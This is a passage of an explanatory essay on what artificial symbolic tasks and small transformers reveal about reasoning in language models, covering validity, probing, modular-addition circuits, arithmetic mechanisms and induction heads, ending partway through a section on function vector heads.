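# What controlled symbolic tasks can and cannot show about reasoning in language models

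## Controlled symbolic tasks and the conclusions drawn from them

A controlled symbolic task is an artificial problem that a computer program generates from known rules. Examples include adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a third, finding a path through a tree, shifting each letter of a word along the alphabet, and moving the disks of the Tower of Hanoi. Researchers use such tasks to study how transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, handle problems that take several steps. Many then draw conclusions about language models in general. Whether that generalization is sound depends largely on the kind of conclusion drawn.

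### The parts of a transformer

A fixed procedure cuts a transformer's input into units called tokens. In ordinary text, a token is a common word or a piece of one. A language model may receive "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry", so *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats trouble with the word's letters as closer to poor eyesight than to poor thinking.

The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The numbers at any point in the stack are the model's activations. Inside a layer, attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then mixes in information from them in proportion to those weights. One of the simplest kinds of head puts most of its weight on the token immediately before. After the last layer, the model outputs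 a probability for every possible next token. Training repeatedly compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and slightly changes the model's parameters (the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it) to make that token more probable. A pretrained language model has been trained this way on an enormous amount of natural text.

In *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation*, Webb and Ramapuram (2026) describe Cadmus, a transformer trained on symbolic programs instead of English text. Its 65 tokens are the instructions of a small programming language for whole numbers, in which "34+7=" states that 3 plus 4 equals 7. The model has 18 layers, 20 attention heads and 280 million parameters. The two Apple researchers trained it to predict the next token of true programs for less than $200 of computing.

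### Why researchers build artificial tasks

Typical tasks are very simple. The set in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) includes copying a string of digits, reversing it, deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, and looking up the value that belongs to a key. A program can compute the correct answer to any of these, so grading requires no human judgment. Researchers can adjust the difficulty by changing the length of the string, such as 16, 64 or 128 symbols, or the number of key-value pairs to search, such as 4, 16 or 64.

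Control over the training data matters at least as much. When researchers test a pretrained model on published questions, its training text may have included those questions or similar ones. Researchers who generate all the training data themselves know what it contains. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) gives this as a main reason for training from scratch, which means starting from random weights and using only the artificial data. Researchers can also change one thing at a time. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), which uses the task of evaluating arithmetic expressions modulo 23, varies only the mix of easy and hard expressions and keeps the model, the training procedure and the rules of the task fixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares clean experiments of this kind to Galileo's at the tower of Pisa.

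A model with two layers and four heads is also small enough for a person to examine one head at a time. Nobody can do that with a commercial language model, so small models have taken on a role that *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) compares to that of laboratory mice.

### Two designs, two different gaps

Researchers can train a small model from scratch on a symbolic task, or they can give the task to a pretrained language model in a prompt. Discussions of the results often do not distinguish between these two kinds of experiment.

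An invented example shows why it matters. Three cups, A, B and C, stand in a row with a ball under A. The puzzle lists swaps, "AB, BC, AC", and asks where the ball ends up. (It goes to B, then C, then back to A.)

Suppose a team trains a four-layer transformer from scratch on puzzles of up to ten swaps. The model answers 99% of new ten-swap puzzles correctly but does no better than guessing at twenty. The team concludes that language models cannot track a changing situation for longer than their training examples did. The team knows that twenty swaps is longer than anything in training because it made the training set, but it did not test a language model. The source setting, meaning the models, data and tasks actually studied, is one small network trained only on cup puzzles. The target setting, to which the conclusion extends, is a population of far larger networks trained on text about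 nearly everything.

A second team gives the same puzzles as prompts to a commercial model, which gets 95% right at ten swaps and 60% at twenty. This model belongs to the population of interest, but it is only one model, tested with one wording. Unlike the first team, the second doesn't know what was in the training data. It may have included thousands of shell-game puzzles, so a correct answer at twenty swaps doesn't necessarily show generalization. A wrong answer might come from the unfamiliar notation or from a limit on how much the model can write before it answers. If the second team's conclusion is about "reasoning" rather than cups, it must also generalize from this task to others, as must the first team's.

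Webb and Ramapuram ran both designs on one task, completing programs that compute two numbers and compare them. Cadmus scored 100% within the range of values in its training set, and OpenAI's GPT-5, working from written instructions, scored 95%. The researchers then reassigned the symbols, so that "9" might stand for six, and told GPT-5 what each symbol now meant. It could no longer give useful answers, and allowing it more output tokens did not fix the problem. Such a renaming would not hinder a network trained from scratch, since "9" starts out as an arbitrary label. But when two equal numbers lay outside Cadmus's training range, it identified them as equal only 46% of the time on average. The comparison favored Cadmus, which had trained on tens of millions of programs in this notation, but the failures are still informative because they have different causes. What GPT-5 had learned elsewhere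 interfered with its use of the new symbols, while Cadmus failed on values that were missing from its training data.

Some experiments fall between the two designs. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers mixed half a million synthetic mathematics problems into the ordinary pretraining of a model with about a billion parameters, partly to see whether results from small specialized models would reappear there. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested predictions about network design from artificial tasks in real pretraining, with up to eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens, and reports that they largely held. Those predictions concerned which designs work better, a narrower question than how language models reason.

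### External and construct validity

Social scientists have long had names for these gaps. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, observe that most experiments are very local while their readers want to learn something general. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for cases outside the experiment. In their work, those cases are other people, settings, treatments and outcomes. For symbolic tasks, they are other models, data and tasks. One of their examples is whether a preschool programme that raised reading scores in Memphis suggests that a similar one would raise mathematics scores in Dallas. This inference goes from one city to another, not from a sample to the population it was drawn from. The step from a four-layer network to a commercial language model is of the same kind. Nobody drew the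 small network at random from the population of language models, so no statistical rule justifies the extension, and it needs an argument about which differences matter.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Reasoning is a construct, meaning that it cannot be observed directly the way height can. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 41% used constructed tasks at least in part (a broader category than symbolic tasks, since it includes invented conversations), and more than a quarter used nothing else. Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Some defects are mundane. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a specific format, so they also tested the separate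 skill of following that format. Questions from an exam that forbids calculators use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a good score on them does not predict performance with awkward numbers.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows one check from psychology. Scores on different tests of the same supposed ability should correlate with each other, and more strongly than they do with scores on tests of other abilities. If models that excel at the cup puzzle were no better than others at tracking who holds which book, the puzzle would be measuring a skill specific to cups. GPT-5's trouble with the renamed symbols raises a similar doubt. The altered test may measure reasoning about programs, or it may measure a different ability, that of overriding a learned association about what "9" means.

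### Existence, limit and mechanism claims

An existence claim is that at least one transformer can do something, or does it in a certain way. A limit claim is that transformers or language models cannot do something, or fail beyond some point. A mechanism claim describes the internal steps a model takes to get from question to answer.

A single success proves an existence claim and refutes the corresponding limit claim. Shadish and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Karl Popper, in which one black swan refutes the statement that all swans are white. A failure proves only that this model, trained and tested this way, did not do the task.

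A small transformer can fail to learn multiplication under one training method and succeed under another. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four heads to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. With standard training on questions and answers, it got less than 1% right, and a model with twelve layers and eight heads did no better. The same small architecture reached 100% when the training examples at first spelled out the intermediate steps and the researchers gradually removed those steps until only the question and the answer remained. Without this last result, the failures under standard training could have been mistaken for a limit of transformers that greater size does not overcome.

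Saying that a transformer "can" do a task may mean that some setting of its parameters does the task, or that a given training method finds such a setting. A transformer with two layers and four heads has such a setting for the multiplication task. Standard training did not find it at the sizes Bai and colleagues tried, though they cite earlier work in which a two-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on multiplication levelled off at 95% accuracy. Repeated failures can make it credible that a training method has a limit, but only a mathematical proof can establish a limit on every possible transformer of a given kind.

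Failures can count as evidence as well as successes, but under different conditions. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, worked out these conditions for the question of what children need to learn grammar. If a model with fewer advantages than a child learns a rule, the child's extra advantages are not necessary for learning it. If a model with every advantage of a child, and more, still fails to learn the rule, we can infer that the child would fail too. Warstadt and Bowman prefer positive results because it is much easier to take advantages away from a model than to give it all those a child has.

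Their reasoning transfers fairly well to symbolic tasks. If a small network with no pretraining learns to follow the cups, it would be surprising if no one could train a large language model to do so. If the small network fails, a large model may still succeed because it has advantages the small one lacks. But pretraining can also hurt, as the renamed symbols showed, and evidence that a large model could learn a task doesn't establish whether it has learned it.

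Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, object that an existence proof of this sort depends on trusting the test. They trained a small transformer on speech to children and compared it with two crude statistical models trained on the same material, which look at no more than five words, or five parts of speech, at a time. On 11 of the 23 parts of a grammar test, at least one of the crude models beat the transformer, so passing those parts is poor evidence of grammatical knowledge. The objection seems right to me, and it applies to symbolic benchmarks as well. If the cup program had happened to leave the ball under A in 80% of its puzzles, a model that always answered "A" would score 80%. A success proves that a model produced the right outputs, but whether it proves an ability is a question of construct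 validity. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the two errors with two students, one who passes by cheating and one who knows the material but fails from anxiety.

The same asymmetry applies to claims about mechanisms. If researchers establish how one network adds, they have proved that at least one transformer adds that way. The claim that all transformers do is much stronger, and one network with a different method would refute it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that every such finding is about a model instance, with a particular architecture, starting weights and training data. He tested how far one finding generalizes, using simple attention heads that attend to the preceding token. In nine training runs at each of four model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, these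 heads emerged at about the same point, after roughly two billion tokens, but their location in the network varied considerably more. All the models learned from the same data, so it is unclear whether the timing would be as consistent with different text.

### Probing and intervention

Most evidence for mechanism claims comes from two techniques. In one of them, probing, the researcher runs a trained model on many inputs, records the activations at some layer, and trains a separate, usually simple, predictor to recover some property of the input from those activations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). If this predictor, called the probe, does well on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property.

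Bai and colleagues probed for the running sum in long multiplication. Number the digits of the two factors $a$ and $b$ from the right, starting at zero. The running sum at position $k$ is

$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1},$$

where $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the previous position. The last digit of $\hat c_k$ is the answer's digit at that position, and whatever is left over after dividing by ten and rounding down is the next carry. For 12 × 34 the running sums are 8, then 6 + 4 = 10 (write 0, carry 1), then 3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408. A model that holds the running sum has all it needs for the next digit. The probe recovered it far more accurately from the network that could multiply than from the one that could not.

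Belinkov's review gives two reasons for caution about probing results. A powerful probe may learn the task by itself, so researchers also test it on randomly assigned labels, which it can only memorize, and compare the two scores. More seriously, information can be present in a model without affecting its answer. In one experiment he discusses, probes recovered a property that was useless for the task the model had learned.

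Researchers can address this second worry by changing some activations while the model is running and observing the output. They can blank out a component (ablation) or overwrite its activations with those from a run on a different input (activation patching). In the cups task, they might copy activations from a puzzle where the ball is under B into a run where it is under C. If the answer switches from C to B, those activations affect the answer, which a probe could not have established. In a related intervention during training, Bai and colleagues added a second objective that rewarded the network for making its running sum readable, and standard training then succeeded. That is better evidence than the probe alone, though it concerns what helps a network learn rather than what a trained network uses.

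Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability papers often claim more than their method supports, and they set out what each technique can show. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. A successful probe shows that one can decode refusal from a layer. A successful intervention shows that changing the layer changes refusal on the prompts tested, but not that the layer is *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect will persist on new kinds of prompt. Similarly, in the cups task, a patch that flips the answer on ten-swap puzzles does not show whether the same activations determine the answer on twenty-swap puzzles, or whether some other part of the network would produce the right answer without them.

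## Modular addition in a one-layer transformer and ordinary addition in language models

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows how a one-layer transformer does modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. The network represents numbers as angles and adds them with trigonometric identities. Later studies looked for the same method in pretrained language models doing ordinary addition. They found numbers stored in a similar way but give conflicting accounts of how the models add them.

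### Addition modulo 113

The network's input was two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and an equals sign. The correct output was the remainder of their sum after division by 113, so for 55 and 71 it was 126 − 113 = 13. Of the 12,769 possible pairs, Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% and tested it on the rest. Its single layer had four attention heads and 512 neurons. (A neuron takes a weighted sum of the activations at one position. In this network it passes the sum on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise.)

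The network memorized the training pairs within about 1,400 passes through them but did poorly on all other pairs. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump grokking. These networks did not grok without some form of regularization, such as weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters during training and so favors solutions with small values.

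### Adding by rotation

Each number $a$ from 0 to $P-1$ is placed on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/P$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores the number as the coordinates of that point, $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. With $P=12$ and $k=1$, the numbers are 30° apart, as on a clock face.

Adding two numbers now means adding their angles, and two identities do this using only the stored coordinates:

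$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The remainder needs no separate step, because $a+b$ and $a+b-P$ differ by whole turns and are therefore the same point on the circle.

The network must then give every candidate answer $c$ a score, called a logit, which it converts into a probability. A third identity supplies the score:

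$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. With a prime modulus such as 113, that happens only when $c$ is the correct remainder.

For 8 + 6 modulo 12 with $k=1$, the angles are 240° and 180°, with cosines −0.5 and −1 and sines −0.87 and 0. The first identity gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the coordinates of the point at 60°, which represents the number 2. Candidate 2 gets a score of 1, candidates 1 and 3 on either side of it get 0.87, and candidate 8, on the opposite side of the circle, gets −1.

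On a circle of 113 numbers, the best wrong answers score much closer to the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies, and only the correct answer scores high on all of them. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

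### The evidence for the algorithm

The first hint was that the network's activations were periodic. Its representation of the input numbers, a and b, substantially used only six of 56 possible frequencies. Nanda and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and they went on to examine the weights between the neurons and the output, which reduce almost entirely to ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. The neuron activity along each pattern is close to a multiple of $\cos(w(a+b))$ or $\sin(w(a+b))$, where w is the frequency, and this accounts for over 90% of its variation. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency.

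They then found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network do much worse. Keeping only those five reduced its loss (the measure of error that training minimizes) by 70%. Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same algorithm, each with its own three or four frequencies.

Once the researchers knew which frequencies the trained network used, they could also measure how well it did with those frequencies alone at earlier stages of training. That performance improved gradually, well before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The jump came while weight decay was removing the memorized answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely.

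This is unusually strong evidence for a claim about mechanism, because it covers the weights, the activations and the effects of intervention. Nanda and colleagues keep the claim narrow, noting that their measures are specific to small networks on one task and that larger models use more circuits for much harder tasks.

### The clock and the pizza

The identities require the network to multiply values that depend on $a$ by values that depend on $b$. Attention can do this because a head's weights depend on the inputs. To see what happens without this ability, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some whose heads gave every token the same fixed weight. Both versions learned the task perfectly, and both put the numbers on circles. The version with ordinary attention added by rotation,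 a method they named the clock, while the version with fixed attention used another method, named the pizza.

A pizza network averages the two points to get their midpoint, which lies inside the circle. On the twelve-hour face, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 210°. The midpoint of 0 and 2, which have the same sum modulo 12, lies at 30°, on the same line through the center. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network has to find the midpoint's line and ignore which side of the center the midpoint is on. Doubling the angle does this, because twice 30° is 60° and twice 210° is 420°, which is also 60° after a full turn. Neurons can approximate the doubling with absolute values and no multiplication, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$.

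The resulting score for candidate $c$ is

$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor measures how far the midpoint is from the center. This is a weakness of the method because it can't distinguish between pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the clock face. For example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both exactly at the center, although the answers are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles at once. The fixed-attention network got 32.8% of its sums right when restricted to one circle and 91.4% with three.

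Zhong and colleagues used the same factor to tell the two methods apart. When they isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%. As they gradually varied attention from fixed to fully adjustable, the networks switched abruptly from pizza to clock. Wider networks switched only when attention was more adjustable.

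Most of the networks used neither the clock nor the pizza algorithm. Only 34% of one-layer networks with perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these networks' methods for later study. Many of the networks had artificially weakened attention, so the percentages do not show how often a standard transformer learns the clock algorithm.

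Nanda and colleagues showed that a one-layer transformer can learn a particular algorithm for modular addition, but it is not the only algorithm that networks learn for this task. Clock and pizza networks use different methods and both reach perfect accuracy, so accuracy alone is not enough to identify which method a network has learned.

The number of algorithms also depends on how abstractly one describes them. According to *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026), a later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), claims that transformers and simpler networks trained on modular addition all implement one abstract algorithm. It is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. If that is right, the clock and the pizza are two versions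 of the same algorithm. Predicting which inputs a network will struggle with would still require knowing which version it uses, since only the pizza has difficulty with opposite pairs.

### Number helices in three language models

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the one-layer network as an example of moving from rote memorization to "principled understanding". But a pretrained language model learned about numbers from text, where sums are not usually taken modulo 113.

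In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the clock algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have between six and eight billion parameters. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

In all three models, the activations for a number $a$ fit a shape called a generalized helix. It combines a line, along which position grows with $a$, and four circles, on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The circle of period 10 gives the last digit, and the circle of period 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. Unlike the arbitrary frequencies of the one-layer network, these periods match decimal notation.

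To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the helix's approximation of the right number's activations. At the most effective layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21 on average. Patching in the real activations raised it by 8.34, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. As a control, they fitted a helix to the numbers in scrambled order, and it had no causal effect.

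Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and later layers turn it into an answer. They take the helix for $a+b$ as compelling evidence that all three models use the clock algorithm.

The experiments do not fully support that conclusion. They did not identify how the models combine the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one, and the paper presents the use of trigonometric identities at that step as a hypothesis. Finding a helix for the sum does not show that the models use the clock method, because a pizza network also produces the angle of $a+b$, only scaled by the extra factor. The paper also acknowledges that the clock could be one of several methods, and that the helix for $a+b$ had less causal influence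 in Llama, the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and Llama3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They tested addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with numbers up to 300. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the network were enough to produce most of the correct answers, and many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely. For 226 − 68, this neuron makes the correct answer, 158, slightly more likely, and other neurons increase its likelihood further. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics" and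 argue that it is neither a robust algorithm nor plain memorization.

An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. The researchers then disabled all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems that fitted the disabled type, and by less on problems that did not. In Pythia, disabling the 25 matching neurons in each layer for each problem brought accuracy close to zero.

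Their account also has gaps. They chose the types after looking at the neurons, and they counted a neuron as an example of a type if its strongest responses overlapped with the expected ones by 60%. A shortage of heuristics also doesn't explain the model's mistakes. Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer was slightly smaller.

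The two studies may partly describe the same neurons in different terms. The heuristic types include neurons that respond to results with a particular last digit or a particular remainder. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe such a neuron as reading a circle of period 10 or 5. Under either account, disabling it would mainly harm sums with that last digit or remainder, so the knockout experiments cannot distinguish between them. The accounts still differ on whether these neurons together follow one rule that holds for all numbers, as a clock would, or add up separate rules that happen to cover most cases.

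### Rough size and last digit in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, computes 36 + 59. They broke the model's activations down into features, components that respond to recognizable properties of the input, and traced which features influenced which others.

Anthropic's researchers found two routes to the answer. One works with approximate sizes and produces an estimate near 92. The other works with last digits. In this route, a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates another feature for sums ending in 5. Together the routes give 95. The researchers compare the last-digit features to a memorized table of one-digit sums, and they call the routes heuristics.

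The same last-digit feature was active in astronomical tables and in references to academic journals. For a journal called *Polymer*, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36, which follows from the journal's first year. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. A heuristic in this sense can be quite general. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the method taught in school, with a carried 1, rather than the mechanism it had used.

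### Months, weekdays and hours

Questions such as "what month is six months after August?" are closer to the original experiment because they require addition modulo 12. Earlier work had shown that language models represent months and weekdays on circles. If the one-layer result carried over directly, a language model would find the answer by rotating around a circle of twelve months.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and only later converts 14 into February. When they copied the relevant activations from the month question into a plain addition problem, the model tended to output 14. Copying activations from 6 + 8 into a month question made it answer February. When the activations came from questions whose answer was March, the model output 3 or 15 depending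 on the underlying sum, which would be impossible if it had already reduced the sum to a month. Even when the model got the month question wrong, the copied activations produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so it had often added correctly and then failed at the conversion.

At the layer that does the addition, the circles had periods such as 2, 5 and 10 but not 12. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons, which fall into groups that each compute the sum for one period. This is the clearest sign so far of a shared addition mechanism in a language model, though it may not be the only influence on the answer. The researchers had to amplify the circles tenfold to steer the model through them, and they infer that the circles alone may not fully override later computation.

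*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) draws on this work to bring the two sides closer. It treats the circuit as a general algorithm made of parallel computations, each ambiguous on its own. A group of neurons that tracks only odd and even cannot distinguish 14 from 16, and one with period 5 cannot distinguish 14 from 19, but together they determine the last digit. On this reading, many partial rules and one general method can be the same mechanism described at different scales. This reading fits Feucht's 28 neurons well, but it does not yet cover the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found for number ranges, or the other three operations.

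### Periodic features without an agreed algorithm

The periodic representation of numbers is what clearly carried over from the small network to language models, though they may have acquired it for a different reason. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in much simpler word representations, and even in counts of how often each number occurs in text.

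Such peaks are also weaker evidence than they look. Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text and tested whether a simple probe could recover a number's last digit. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, stayed at chance even though its peak at period 10 was larger. A peak shows that the average representation differs between last digits, but individual numbers may vary so much around those averages that the groups overlap. Fu and colleagues direct this criticism at Nanda and colleagues, among others. It applies to the first, suggestive line of evidence in Nanda and colleagues' paper, but much less to that paper's weight analysis and ablations.

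Periodic representations of the inputs do not guarantee a periodic representation of the sum either. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports results from a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained further on arithmetic. A probe recovered the last digits of the two inputs 87.0% and 98.1% of the time, but the last digit of their sum only 12.7% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. Kantamneni and Tegmark had found a helical representation of the sum in larger models, so whether the sum is represented periodically may depend on the model, its training or where in the model one looks.

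No study has yet shown that a single clean algorithm explains all of a language model's addition. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) calls the mechanisms "debated" and proposes another, in which the model tracks the carry as a continuous quantity and sometimes rounds it wrongly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) suggests why the mechanisms in small networks may look cleaner. Its small transformer, trained only to multiply, developed an explicit representation of the carry, whereas the training data of large pretrained models never required them to carry systematically. Tokenization may also matter. Kantamneni and Tegmark, and Nikankin and colleagues, studied numbers that the model receives as single tokens, and both teams expect that models that receive numbers digit by digit could add differently.

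## Two small-model accounts of in-context learning

Most language models continue the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" with "late". The prompt never states the task, and the model's parameters do not change while it runs, yet two examples are enough for it to give opposites. In-context learning is this ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Two well-known explanations came from studies of small transformers. One is that pairs of attention heads find earlier patterns in the text and continue them. The other is that the model runs gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks, on the examples in its prompt.

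### The induction circuit

An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query from the current token, and another list, called a key, from each token it can attend to. The better a token's key matches the query, the more weight that token gets. Each of these tokens also has a third list, called a value, which holds the information the head copies from that token.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied transformers with at most two layers of attention heads and no neurons. In the two-layer models they found a circuit that completes repeated sequences. Suppose that A is followed by B, and the model later reaches A again (A B … A). A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it (the kind of head that Trott tracked across training runs) and copies information about that earlier token to the current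 position, so the activations at B's position record that the preceding token was A. A head in the second layer computes its query from the latest A and compares it with keys that reflect what came before each position. The best match is at B, so the head attends to B and raises B's logit. Elhage and colleagues named this second head an induction head.

A single layer can't do this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that B and the second A share no information at the start, so an earlier layer has to supply the shared information.

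The rule works for any A and B. Elhage and colleagues tested it on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where tokens are predictable only from the repetition, and the heads still attended to the right places. The heads' weights also had the form that matching and copying require. The researchers left applying the finding to larger models for a follow-up.

### From small models to large ones

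In that follow-up, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. They analyzed 34 models, the largest with about 13 billion parameters. Since nobody could work out the large models' circuits from their weights, the researchers defined an induction head by its behavior on a repeated random sequence. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and make that token more likely to be predicted next.

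Olsson and colleagues also measured in-context learning, by comparing the model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Later tokens are easier to predict if the model uses what came before. Most researchers instead measure few-shot accuracy, which means giving a model a few examples of a task and counting its correct answers. The loss comparison doesn't depend on a choice of tasks.

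In every model with more than one layer, this gap jumped early in training, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss here) to about 0.4, and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models did not form induction heads, and their gap stayed small.

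The models' predictions changed as one would expect from induction heads. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Induction heads and the sudden improvement in in-context learning could have a common cause, so the researchers intervened. They altered the architecture so that a head's keys could include the preceding token, which lets a single layer do what the two-head circuit does. One-layer models then showed the sudden improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier. The researchers also removed individual heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads eliminated almost all of the measured in-context learning. In small models that also had neurons, it clearly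 reduced in-context learning, but the researchers considered this only suggestive evidence that induction heads were the main mechanism.

They had no ablations for the full-scale models. Their evidence there was that the two changes coincided, though they had only 15 snapshots of training, that the measurements looked alike in small and large models, and that a few heads were more versatile than their definition required. One induction head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the corresponding words in English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another handled lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type.

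Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as "strong, causal" for small attention-only models and "medium, correlational" for large ones. They also raised a serious alternative explanation. The sudden change may occur when a model gains a general ability to combine heads from different layers, and in a large model other combinations might matter more than induction heads.

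Some later accounts did not keep this distinction. Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that the findings "carry over" to full-scale transformers, but said only that induction heads "appear to strongly contribute" to some of the larger models' behaviors. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) says Olsson and colleagues showed that ablating the heads "wipes out most in-context learning", but does not mention that they ablated heads only in small models.

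### Function vector heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024) later ran the missing experiment in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They removed the 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B with the strongest induction behavior, and the model became substantially worse at recognizing abstract patterns from a few examples. Removing a random 1% of heads lowered its performance by at most 5.8% on the tasks with two possible answers.

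In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) argue that the effects attributed to induction heads in such experiments came from different heads. Two earlier teams had found that some heads produce a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. For the prompt about opposites, it would represent something like "give the opposite". Adding this vector to the model's activations can make the model perform the task without any examples.

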